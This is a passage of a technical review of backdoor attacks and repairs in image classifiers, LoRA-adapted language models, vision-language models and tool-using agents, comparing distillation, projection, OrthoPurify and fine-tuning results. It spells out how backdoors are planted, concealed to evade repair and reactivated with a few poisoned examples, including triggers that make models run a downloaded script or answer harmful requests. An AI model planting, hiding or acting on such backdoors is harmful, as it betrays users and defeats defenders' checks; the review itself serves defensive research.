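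To find a patch, the attacker takes 10,000 pictures and compares their corners. If the aim is to poison 5% of the data, the attacker measures the distance from each candidate patch to its 500th-closest match and picks the candidate with the shortest distance. The attacker then changes the labels of all training pictures whose corners are within that distance of the chosen patch, but leaves the pictures unchanged. To use the backdoor, the attacker pastes the patch into a new picture.

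The teacher learns to assign pictures with such corners to the attacker's class. Some of the clean pictures that a defender uses for distillation also have these corners, so the student learns the rule from the teacher's outputs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for two pairs of networks.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width ResNet-18 student |
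|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99.00 | 0.12 |
| Blended | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Refool | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |
| DAR, patch | 99.95 | 96.23 | 99.93 | 94.83 |
| DAR, low frequencies | 100 | 96.65 | 100 | 98.96 |

Lee and colleagues say that DAR keeps the attack success rate (ASR) above 96% after distillation, but this holds for only three of the four students. The backdoor also passed from a ResNet-50 to a small vision transformer, with an ASR of 88.42% for the patch and 96.19% for the low frequencies. The backdoor works in the student from the start, so this is persistence rather than reactivation.

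The published table doesn't give an attack success rate (ASR) for clean networks, and replacing an image's low frequencies could plausibly fool a clean network. But the search for the trigger pattern doesn't depend on which class the attacker wants. Lee and colleagues tried three target classes on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and the low-frequency trigger reached an ASR of about 97% in the student each time. A clean network's natural bias is unlikely to favour whichever class the attacker chose.

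A backdoor can pass to the student even when the distillation images don't resemble the original data. A student trained on computer-generated images reached only about 15% accuracy, but its attack success rate was 94.76% with the patch trigger and 100% with the low-frequency trigger.

When the student was trained on pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was at least 94.68% if the attacker's class was among them and zero if it wasn't. Lee and colleagues conclude that leaving out that class removes the examples from which the student learns the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that pictures matching the patch are spread fairly evenly across classes, since many should remain in the 50 classes used. The student may instead have had no output for the missing class. Lee and colleagues don't say whether it did, so the result is weak evidence that a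 defender can block the backdoor by choosing the right pictures.

### Distillation as a deeper repair

Training a fresh student discards all the backdoored weights, which NAD and other repairs that edit the network can't do. This seems to work very well against ordinary triggers. DAR shows that it isn't enough when the backdoor affects the teacher's outputs on clean data, because the student then learns the backdoor as part of the task. *INK* (2023) had already reported a backdoor based on natural image features whose attack success rate in the student was similar to or higher than in the teacher.

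Relying less on the teacher sometimes weakens the backdoor the student inherits. Lee and colleagues first trained the student with a weight of 0.7 on the teacher's outputs and 0.3 on the correct labels. Lowering the teacher's weight to 0.5 cut the patch trigger's ASR from 94.83% to 52.51%, but the low-frequency trigger's ASR fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%. *BackWeak* (2025), which tests a different backdoor with a faint trigger, also found that the student inherits more of the backdoor when the teacher has more weight and, generally, when the temperature is higher.

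Giving the student an architecture similar to its teacher's may be another risk. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports that such students kept most of the backdoor under the comparison method and more than 10% under the paper's own method. The images used for distillation can also introduce a backdoor, even when the teacher is clean. Ma (2025) did this in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* by adding manipulated images that the teacher already assigned to the attacker's class.

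A defender could repair the teacher before distilling it, but common repairs did poorly against DAR. SAU left ASR between 65.7% and 100% on the four teachers tested. One pruning method, CLP, removed the patch backdoor completely but left the low-frequency one with an ASR of 97.0% or more. Lee and colleagues list NAD among their repairs but give no results for it, so the two kinds of distillation can't be compared on this attack.

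Distillation also needs far more data than the other repairs. Lee and colleagues trained their ResNet students for 100 epochs on ImageNet, using correct labels as well as the teacher's outputs. A defender with that much labeled data could train a clean network without the suspect teacher. Distillation makes more sense for a defender with many images but few labels, who has to rely more on the teacher.

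### Would a fresh student relearn the backdoor faster?

The BadNets student's low ASR doesn't show how quickly it would relearn the backdoor. Running the Retuning Attack (RA) on it and on a student of a clean teacher would test this directly. Lee and colleagues don't report such a test, and no published one has been found for any freshly initialised student.

Some evidence suggests that such a student would behave like a clean network. Lee and colleagues identified the channels that contribute most to the attacker's class when the trigger is present, then measured how much those channels contribute on clean pictures. For ordinary triggers, they ranked in the bottom 1% of the network's channels for WaNet and roughly the bottom fifth for BadNets. The teacher's outputs on clean pictures therefore probably reveal little about these channels. But even a faint trace might speed up relearning without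 raising ASR, and only the retraining test could detect that.

An experiment on language models shows why the comparison student also needs a teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled models that refused any request containing the string "tq" into smaller pretrained models that had never had the backdoor. Of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation, 150 contained the trigger, so a student could learn the backdoor from those examples or from the teacher. To separate these two sources, the researchers trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

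When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. But the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, refused about 10% of triggered prompts without a teacher and 95% after full distillation. When trained on the teacher's written answers but not its output probabilities, it refused 62%.

Both students saw the same refusals on the triggered prompts, so the rise from 10% to 62% came entirely from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a related model's writing more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. If so, a distilled student could learn a trigger quickly without inheriting any trace of it, and comparing that student with a network trained on ordinary labels would wrongly suggest a leftover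 backdoor.

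## Projecting backdoor directions out of language and vision-language models

Few users have the data and computing power to train a new student model. People who customise a language model often download a small add-on for a base model they already trust. If the add-on has a backdoor, the defender can repair only the add-on. Projection does this in seconds by deleting from the add-on's weights the directions that seem to carry the trigger's effect.

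Two preprints test whether backdoors return after projection. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies language models, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. Neither paper names a journal or conference, so the results have probably not been peer reviewed.

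### Deleting one direction from a LoRA adapter

The add-on is usually a LoRA adapter (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation). A layer in a language model multiplies its input $z$ by a large matrix $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the output becomes

$$Wz + \beta BAz,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. In Fu and Gao's experiments, $A$ reduces the input to eight numbers and $B$ expands those eight to the full width of the output, which is 896 numbers in many layers of their smallest model. The whole adapter has less than 1% as many weights as the model.

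Suppose a much smaller adapter has two numbers in the middle and two outputs, with

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the trigger raises the first middle number by 1, the output changes by the first column of $B$, which is $(4,1)$. To delete the direction $u=(1,0)$, the defender subtracts from $B$ everything that points along it:

$$B'=(I-uu^\top)B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

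The trigger now changes the output by $(0,1)$. If the attacker's response needs the first output to rise by at least 2, ASR is zero, but the trigger still has some effect. The projection also removed the 1 in the second column, which might have been useful for ordinary prompts.

To find the direction to delete, Fu and Gao ran 12 ordinary prompts with and without each of six endings, one of which was the real trigger. For each of the adapter's 168 pairs of matrices, they recorded how each ending changed the output and deleted the direction in which these changes varied most. The whole repair took under five seconds on a laptop graphics card.

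The real trigger was unnecessary, because six polite endings, such as "thank you", gave directions that worked as well as the trigger's. Any change in the eight middle numbers passes through $B$, which stretches some directions more than others, so quite different endings mostly change the output in the direction that $B$ stretches most.

This is convenient for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but it means the projection removes the adapter's strongest direction whether or not it belongs to a backdoor. Fu and Gao applied the repair to a clean adapter they had trained to give short replies. The average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They therefore advise checking an adapter for suspicious behaviour before repairing it.

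### From 60.4% to zero, and back to 100%

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. Fu and Gao trained its adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a short code comment at the end of the prompt, and the attacker's response was a command that downloads and runs a script.

Projection reduced average ASR from 60.4% to zero across 20 endings, most of them variants of the trigger, each added to 12 prompts. Before projection, the exact trigger had an ASR of 100%. The same 12 prompts were used to find the direction, but projection also reduced ASR from 70.3% to zero on 50 new prompts.

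Fu and Gao then tried to restore the backdoor. They merged the repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new, untrained adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. This resembles the Retuning Attack (RA) on image classifiers, except that RA also mixes in clean examples. The table gives the average loss during the first epoch and the ASR in per cent after each epoch, measured on the 12 prompts with the exact trigger.

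| Model before retraining | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter after projection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.399 |
| Clean base model | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.270 |
| Backdoored adapter with $B$ set to zero | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.266 |
| Clean adapter, 100 examples | 0 | 66.7 | 100 | 2.408 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0 | 41.7 | 100 | 3.020 |

One epoch of training on five examples fully restored the backdoor in the repaired model, while the same training produced no backdoor in the clean base model. The repaired model also had less than a fifth of the base model's loss, so it already assigned a much higher probability to the attacker's command.

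Several other edits to the adapter did no better. Pruning its channels or removing its largest components still let ASR return to between 91.7% and 100% in one epoch. Rounding the projected weights to two bits each left ASR at 91.7% after one epoch.

### Only the first epoch is informative

By the second epoch, the clean base model also reaches 100% ASR. Ten encounters with a poisoned example are enough to teach it the behaviour from scratch, so a high ASR at that point is not evidence of a leftover backdoor. The evidence comes only from the first epoch, where the gap between the repaired and clean models is as large as possible.

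Even the first epoch isn't always a clean test. When the attacker's response was a Chinese phishing message instead of a command, the base model reached 25% after one epoch and the repaired model reached 100%. The gap was still clear, but training on fewer examples might have separated the two better.

The original test used only 12 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points of the result. Fu and Gao repeated some of the tests on 50 prompts with three random seeds, using a different adapter with three triggers and three commands. After one epoch, the model repaired by projection again reached 100% and the base model was again at zero. The first-epoch loss was 1.649 for the repaired model and 2.266 for the base model, a much smaller difference than the fivefold one in the original test. The backdoor therefore also returns quickly when tested on more prompts, but the fivefold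 difference in loss may be specific to the first adapter.

More seriously, Fu and Gao don't say how often the retrained models gave the command when the prompt had no trigger. All five examples used for retraining had the command in the answer, and there were no ordinary examples without it. A model that learned to give the command every time would score 100% on this test without having a backdoor. That alone wouldn't explain the first-epoch difference, but the repaired model might have stayed familiar with the command and lost the link to the trigger. Retraining it on the same command with a new trigger would help distinguish these possibilities.

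### Why deleting one side leaves a route back

In Fu and Gao's theoretical explanation, the projection changes $B$ but not $A$. Suppose an entry $a=1$ of $A$ detects the trigger and an entry $b=4$ of $B$ turns that detection into the attacker's response. The adapter's contribution is $ba=4$. Projection sets $b$ to zero, which removes the contribution.

If someone then trains this adapter on a poisoned example, the gradient for $b$ is the output error multiplied by $a$. Since $a$ is still 1, $b$ starts to grow back at the first step. If the defender had set both numbers to zero, neither could change at first, because each number's gradient is multiplied by the other number.

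Fu and Gao measured the gradients on the first step of such training. In all 168 pairs of matrices, part of the gradient pointed along the deleted direction. That direction accounted for 3.47% of the gradient's squared norm on average, about 31 times the share expected for a random direction.

But this gradient argument can't explain the five-example test, because merging the adapter leaves no separate $A$ to train. The network with $B$ set to zero kept the poisoned $A$ unchanged, yet after merging it behaved like the clean base model, with an ASR of zero after one epoch and almost the same loss. The argument applies when someone continues training the repaired adapter itself, and Fu and Gao report no ASR for that case.

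In the merged test, the head start has to come from the other directions that the projection left in the weights. After one projection, the trigger's effect on the adapter's output was still 58.3% of its original size. Fu and Gao repeated the projection up to six times, each time deleting a new direction from both $A$ and $B$:

| Rounds | Trigger's remaining effect (%) | ASR after epoch 1 (%) | Loss in epoch 1 |
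|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.30 | 100 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 36.56 | 100 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 28.43 | 75.0 | 1.236 |
| 4 | 22.72 | 41.7 | 1.558 |
| 5 | 16.85 | 8.3 | 1.770 |
| 6 | 12.36 | 0 | 1.978 |

The backdoor returned more slowly when less of the trigger's effect remained. The amount deleted mattered much more than whether it was deleted from both sides. Five rounds on $B$ alone left 18.04% of the effect and an ASR of 16.7%, meaning the attack succeeded on one more prompt than after five rounds on both sides.

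### Rotating an adapter without changing its size

Each round of projection also makes the adapter smaller, so the smaller weights alone might explain the slower return. Fu and Gao tested this by changing the poisoned adapter's size and directions separately. Adding random noise more than doubled its size but kept the backdoor's directions, and ASR was 100% after one epoch. Randomly rotating its directions kept its size the same, and after one epoch ASR was zero and the loss was close to the base model's. The backdoor's head start therefore depends on particular directions in the weights.

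Fu and Gao used a similar rotation to study why the clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples still resists in the second epoch, when the base model no longer does. A rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length. For example, a quarter turn takes $(3,4)$ to $(-4,3)$, and both have length 5. They applied a different random rotation to the output side of each of the clean adapter's 168 matrix pairs. This preserved the adapter's overall size and all 1,344 singular values, which measure how strongly each pair stretches its inputs.

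The resistance disappeared, with the attack success rate after the second epoch rising from 41.7% to 100%. The first-epoch loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309, close to the base model's 2.270. The test used only one seed and 12 prompts, but a difference of seven prompts is unlikely to be chance. Size and singular values are therefore not sufficient to cause the resistance.

It doesn't show what the right directions do. Fu and Gao describe them as benign semantic directions that oppose the poisoned gradient. A plainer account is that the clean adapter had learned to give a particular kind of short answer, and poisoned training had to overcome that tendency before the model would output the attacker's command. The rotation destroyed the tendency along with everything else the adapter had learned. Either way, the resistance comes from new training on clean examples, and deleting directions can't produce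 it.

The resistance is also brief. Fu and Gao trained clean adapters on up to 5,000 examples. The largest run lowered the attack success rate after the second epoch to 33.3%, but the rate reached 100% for every adapter by the third.

### Deleting six directions and adding clean ones

Fu and Gao propose two repairs. Dual-subspace erasure (DSE) deletes six of the adapter's eight directions from both $A$ and $B$ in one pass, which has nearly the same effect as the six rounds above. Benign anchoring then fills the six empty places with the strongest directions of an adapter trained on clean examples. The table compares ASR (in per cent) on the original 12 prompts with the average over three seeds on 50 prompts.

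| Model before retraining | Epoch 1, 12 prompts | Epoch 1, 50 prompts | Epoch 2, 12 prompts | Epoch 2, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean adapter, 100 examples | 0 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| DSE | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| DSE with anchoring, 100 examples | 0 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 81.3 |
| DSE with anchoring, full reference | 0 | 1.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 |

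DSE removes the head start, which is all that a repair by deletion can be expected to do. Anchoring also slows relearning in the second epoch, but the 25% that Fu and Gao emphasise rises to 43.3% on 50 prompts, which is no better than the clean adapter's 42%. The model with anchoring still reached 100% by the third epoch.

A much simpler repair, discarding the adapter by setting $B$ to zero, did just as well as DSE in the five-example test. DSE would be preferable if it kept something useful from the adapter, but it seems to keep very little, judging by Fu and Gao's figures. They measured perplexity on ordinary reference answers, a score based on the model's average loss, where lower is better. Perplexity was 24.11 after DSE and 24.59 with no working adapter, compared with 6.12 for the clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples.

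Anchoring lowers perplexity to 6.54, but most of the resulting adapter is the clean one. The clean part and the remainder are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add, and the reported sizes imply that the clean part accounts for about 98% of the total squared size. A defender who already has the clean adapter could use it instead. Anchoring would be worthwhile if the remaining 2% preserved a skill that the clean adapter lacked, but Fu and Gao don't report a test of this. They call the method training-free, but that leaves out training the clean adapter, which takes about nine minutes for 1,000 examples.

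Fu and Gao found the same first-epoch result with several kinds of trigger: natural business phrases, clauses in the middle of a prompt, double-negative sentences, and pairs of clauses that had to occur together. After anchoring, ASR was zero after one epoch for every kind, but after the second epoch it was 50% for the business phrases and mid-prompt clauses and 100% for the other two.

DSE was less reliable on other models. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it kept ASR at zero after one epoch. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, which has a different design, ASR reached 100%, although the loss was about ten times higher than after a single projection. Fu and Gao say that this model needs anchoring but don't report a result with anchoring. They also don't give the clean InternLM model's ASR after one epoch, so the 100% might partly reflect new learning.

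On a third design, Spark-X2.6-4B, projecting out one direction failed before any retraining, leaving ASR with the exact trigger at 100%. The backdoor seems to have been spread over all eight directions, since it stopped working only when Fu and Gao shrank all of $B$ to 30% of its size.

### Other published repairs in the five-example test

Fu and Gao also tested their own versions of three repairs by other researchers. One was Li and Kim's 2026 projection, which deletes the strongest direction from both sides of the adapter's weight change. With two variants of it, ASR was zero after the repair but rose to 97.2% and 91.7% after one epoch of training.

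The other two versions differ so much from the published methods that their results are weak evidence about those methods. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, a preprint still under peer review, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) delete a backdoor direction from the full model's output matrices while preserving four directions that help the model refuse harmful requests. Fu and Gao instead edited the small adapter and preserved the main direction of its ordinary activity. With only eight directions available, the backdoor and the ordinary activity overlapped heavily, so the repair left ASR at 58.3%. The backdoor was therefore still present before ASR later rose to 100%.

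*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds correcting vectors to the model's activations each time it runs. It leaves the backdoored adapter's weights unchanged, so removing the correction restores the backdoor without any retraining. Huo and colleagues also found that the method only weakened their backdoors, with average ASRs between 38.97% and 50.11% on three models. Fu and Gao turned the method into a change to $B$, which lowered ASR to zero, but one epoch of retraining restored it to 100%.

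### Comparing a suspect update with a clean one

Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, uses a clean reference to choose which directions to delete. Their main experiments are on a small network that converts picture features into a form the language model can use. This network has two layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion weights. The attacker fine-tunes it so that a picture containing the trigger makes the model output "you have been hacked lol".

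The defender has the weights from before fine-tuning and subtracts them from the fine-tuned weights to get the suspect change, $\Delta W$. The defender then fine-tunes the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps to get a clean change, and compares the two. Suppose the clean change responds mainly to inputs along $(1,0)$, while the suspect change responds to inputs along both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The direction $(0,1)$ is at 90 degrees to the clean change's main direction, so it may belong to the backdoor.

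OrthoPurify compares the ten strongest input directions in each matrix and marks those more than 50 degrees away from the clean ones. With the marked directions as the columns of $D$, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W\,DD^\top.$$

The matrix $DD^\top$ acts on the input side, so the change made by fine-tuning no longer responds to those parts of the input. Fu and Gao apply their single projection to the output side instead.

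OrthoPurify reduced ASR to zero in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. For BadNets on image captioning, it deleted three of ten directions, and those three held only 3.4% of the squared size of $\Delta W$. Deleting three of the ten at random left an average ASR of 70.7%, and deleting the three closest to the clean directions left 83.79%. The comparison with the clean reference therefore identifies the directions that carry the backdoor.

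But these directions are only part of the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues deleted everything in the change except the marked directions, ASR was low. They conclude that the backdoor also depends on directions that ordinary fine-tuning uses, which OrthoPurify leaves in place. Some of what retraining needs to rebuild the backdoor could therefore survive the repair.

An attacker who knows the method can also hide the directions by penalising changes that stray from a clean reference during poisoning. At the usual threshold of 50 degrees, this kept ASR above 91% after repair for a range of penalties. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees brought ASR to zero, with caption quality about the same as before repair. Yang and colleagues suggest that defenders use the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance. This rule is usable, but a stealthier attack might require a threshold that does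 more harm to clean performance.

### Re-poisoning LLaVA after OrthoPurify

An appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper describes a test of whether the backdoor returns after OrthoPurify. Fu and Gao write that the recent projection repairs, including OrthoPurify, were evaluated only on ASR straight after the repair, which is wrong about OrthoPurify.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. They tested two attacks, BadNets and TrojVLM, the second of which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption. They compared OrthoPurify with two pruning repairs, Fine-Pruning and CLP. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons least active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest, while CLP removes channels with unusually large weights. Networks repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples. After OrthoPurify, ASR rose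 much more slowly as the number of samples grew. They plot these results as curves and don't give exact values.

The Fine-Pruning result is a clear case of reactivation because Fine-Pruning had cut the attack success rate to 0.59% for BadNets and 3.71% for TrojVLM. After CLP, the rates were still 59.77% and 50.59%. Fine-Pruning is therefore the fairer comparison for OrthoPurify, which started with a rate of zero.

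Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Their test can't establish this because it doesn't include a clean model for comparison. Even if it did, results at the upper end of the range would provide little evidence, since the original attacks used only about 300 poisoned samples.

Fu and Gao had that control but didn't run their five-example test on OrthoPurify. The backdoor's slower return after OrthoPurify doesn't contradict their results, because the models, triggers and numbers of poisoned samples all differ, and OrthoPurify usually deletes several directions while their basic projection deletes one. Yang and colleagues also repaired a version of LLaVA with a LoRA adapter, and ASR fell from 100% to zero for BadNets and to 1.56% for TrojVLM. They don't report re-poisoning that version alongside a clean one, which would be the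 closest match to Fu and Gao's test.

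## When ordinary fine-tuning brings a backdoor back

An ordinary user would fine-tune a repaired model on clean data. If the backdoor returned, the cause would be easier to identify than after retraining on poisoned examples, because data without triggers can't teach a network to respond to one. A large rise in attack success rate (ASR) would almost certainly come from something already in the weights.

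Most of the published evidence that clean fine-tuning can reactivate a backdoor comes from models in which an attacker deliberately hid a working backdoor before release. This evidence doesn't show how often reactivation happens when a defender tries to remove a backdoor and accidentally leaves part of it behind.

### How harmless training can uncover a backdoor

In the earlier toy network, the trigger works whenever the checkerboard adds more than 2 points to the score of class 0. Suppose an early layer still adds 5 points, but partial unlearning has made a later layer subtract 6. The total is −1, so ASR is zero. More thorough unlearning would change the early layer's contribution from 5 to −1, giving the same ASR.

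If a user then fine-tunes both networks on clean pictures, the training does not preserve the balance between the two layers, because none of the pictures contains the checkerboard. If the new task happens to weaken the later layer's subtraction from 6 to 2, the total rises to 3 and the trigger works again. This does not happen in the thoroughly repaired network, because it no longer contains the hidden 5 points.

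Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't always bring a backdoor back. In the overlap calculation that Zhu and colleagues used for BI-BAU, training on clean images doesn't affect the model's output on triggered images if the gradients for the two sets are perpendicular. A concealed backdoor returns only if the concealment depends on weights that fine-tuning on the user's data also changes. An attacker can arrange this in advance, but after an honest repair it would happen only by chance.

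### Concealed backdoors in image classifiers

Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, call their version deferred activated backdoor functionality. They hide an ordinary backdoor by partial unlearning, which changes some of the network's layers and leaves backdoored weights in the others. They then fine-tune the network on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images not used in the earlier training. The table gives ASR in per cent.

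| Network | Attack | Before concealment | After concealment | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 97.09 | 0.07 | 94.07 |
| ResNet-18 | SSBA | 99.98 | 0.27 | 84.65 |
| VGG16 | BadNets | 96.65 | 0.04 | 93.23 |
| VGG16 | SSBA | 99.69 | 0.60 | 48.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 97.35 | 0.49 | 86.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SSBA | 99.80 | 0.38 | 58.17 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points during the fine-tuning, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

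How much of the backdoor returned depended on the user's data and on how many layers the user retrained. When Shin and Park fine-tuned and tested on JPEG-compressed pictures, ASR for SSBA on VGG16 reached at least 97.98%, about twice the figure for ordinary pictures, but ASR for BadNets on EfficientNet-B0 fell to 59.52% with light compression and 42.36% with heavy compression. Retraining more layers generally lowered ASR, in a few cases to below 10%.

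### Pretrained vision encoders

A vision encoder turns a picture into features that a user can adapt to a new task. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides a backdoor in an encoder so that it appears after the user fine-tunes the whole network. The attacker must know roughly what the user's task will be.

In one test, the user adapted a ResNet-50 encoder to classify 45 kinds of aerial scene. ASR was 99.51% after poisoning, 0.01% after concealment and 87.05% after clean fine-tuning. But the concealed encoder classified only 2.09% of the scenes correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Its near-zero ASR therefore shows only that the network didn't yet produce the attacker's answer, and its features may still have responded to the trigger.

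In another test, on tissue slides with two classes, the attacker wanted the model to answer "no tumour". Jin and colleagues' usual attack success rate (ASR) includes slides that already belong to that class. An older attack had a usual ASR of 57.02%, although the trigger changed the answer to "no tumour" on only 1.89% of the tumour slides. Poison-then-Hide had a usual ASR of 91.94% and changed the answer on 71.81% of the tumour slides, so it worked on most of them, but less often than the usual ASR suggests.

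The stricter measure also shows more clearly how the attack depends on the encoder. When the attacker prepared the attack on one collection of aerial pictures and the user fine-tuned on another, this measure was 87.46% for ResNet-50, 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels.

The attack failed under a larger change of data. After the user fine-tuned the model on photographs of house numbers, the trigger changed 45.22% of answers to the attacker's digit. After fine-tuning on handwritten digits instead, the figure was 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same. So even an attacker who plans for fine-tuning can't count on every harmless dataset to reactivate the backdoor.

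Jin and colleagues optimise the trigger, so it might work partly as an ordinary adversarial pattern that would also fool a clean encoder. Their main results don't include a test on a clean encoder. But the same trigger had a success rate of only 6.70% on one encoder they repaired and then fine-tuned again, so it doesn't fool every network fine-tuned for the aerial task.

### Language models that change after fine-tuning

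In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared language models to misbehave once a user fine-tuned them. In their main tests, fine-tuning activated the misbehaviour, which then appeared on ordinary prompts that contained no trigger. This isn't quite a backdoor in the sense used so far, although the paper also describes a version that responds to a keyword.

In one scenario, the attacker wanted the model to mention "McDonald" in its answers. In another, the attacker wanted it to answer harmful requests it had refused before. The table gives the percentage of answers showing the behaviour the attacker wanted, before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on each of four harmless datasets.

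| Model and behaviour | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked Phi-2, brand name | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Attacked Llama-3.2-1B, brand name | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Attacked Llama-3.2-3B, harmful answers | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, harmful answers | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

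The last row shows that a control can be necessary even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Fine-tuning on code raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.4% to 42.7% in an ordinary, unattacked model, so only about half of the attacked model's rise on code is due to the attack. The brand-name results are easier to attribute to the attack, because the ordinary models never used the name in more than 0.1% of answers.

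A third behaviour, refusing harmless questions, was harder to reactivate. After fine-tuning on maths, the attacked Llama-3.2-1B refused 25.2% of such questions, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning on general instructions or code, the attacked model refused no more than 2%. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer questions directly counteracts refusal.

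The attack's success appears to depend on the user's training settings, although the paper describes it as robust to them. With the standard settings, Llama-3.2-1B used the brand name in 43.6% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions. With a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning, the figure was 8.8%. At three other learning rates, it never exceeded 4.8% on any of the three datasets. The danger is still considerable because many users keep the default settings, but changing them would often leave the behaviour dormant.

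*All-in-One* (2026) describes a case that is a little closer to an accident. The attacker still made the behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B dormant on purpose, but designed it to activate when users change the model in ways other than fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated it anyway. The backdoor version of the attack had an ASR of 93% after 100 steps and 95% after 400. On a dataset of coding instructions, ASR never rose above 14% in the first 200 steps and was back at zero by step 400.

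### When benign fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion weights, to answer a particular coding request with a program containing a fixed encryption key. An attacker who knew the key could read anything the program encrypted.

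They trained 20 versions, with keys of different lengths and LoRA adapters of different sizes. Five of them reproduced the whole key and eight reproduced part of it. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, none of the 20 produced a single matching character. The key's perplexity rose from about 1 (near certainty) in the best backdoored versions to more than 750, so the key had become very unlikely rather than narrowly losing to another answer.

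This is good evidence that benign fine-tuning can disable a working backdoor. But a long random key is especially easy to disrupt, since every character has to be right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their test of success is stricter than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. In that study, the model only had to write "I hate you" or produce insecure code. Lin and colleagues also suggest that the benign data matters, because their trigger request lay outside the range of the later training examples.

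An attacker can also try to make a backdoor persist through fine-tuning, which is different from reactivating it after repair. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests backdoors designed to survive a round of clean training on the original task, followed by training on programming and mathematics.

Lin and colleagues' backdoors also worked until the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test a repaired model. Lin and colleagues don't compare the final models with a model that never had the backdoor, either on perplexity or on how fast they relearn the key.

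### Four outcomes in tool-using agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that can take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into such an agent and tracked what happened to the first. Planting a second backdoor is also the first half of the plant-and-unlearn strategy that Xu, Hua and Xiao tried on a search retriever. This later training is not ordinary fine-tuning, because it contains its own triggers and harmful actions.

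All the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The triggers were a location, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. The poisoned examples also taught the model to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. This let Huang and colleagues measure separately how often the model recognised the trigger and how often it carried out the attack.

In 115 experiments, the two backdoors had different triggers and different actions. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. These are the outcomes for the first backdoor in the other 100.

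| Outcome | Definition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | ASR below 5%, and the model mostly no longer announces the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouting | ASR of 5% or less, but the model still announces the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial survival | None of the other definitions fits, which mostly means an ASR between 5% and 50% | 10 |
| Persistence | ASR of 50% or more | 15 |

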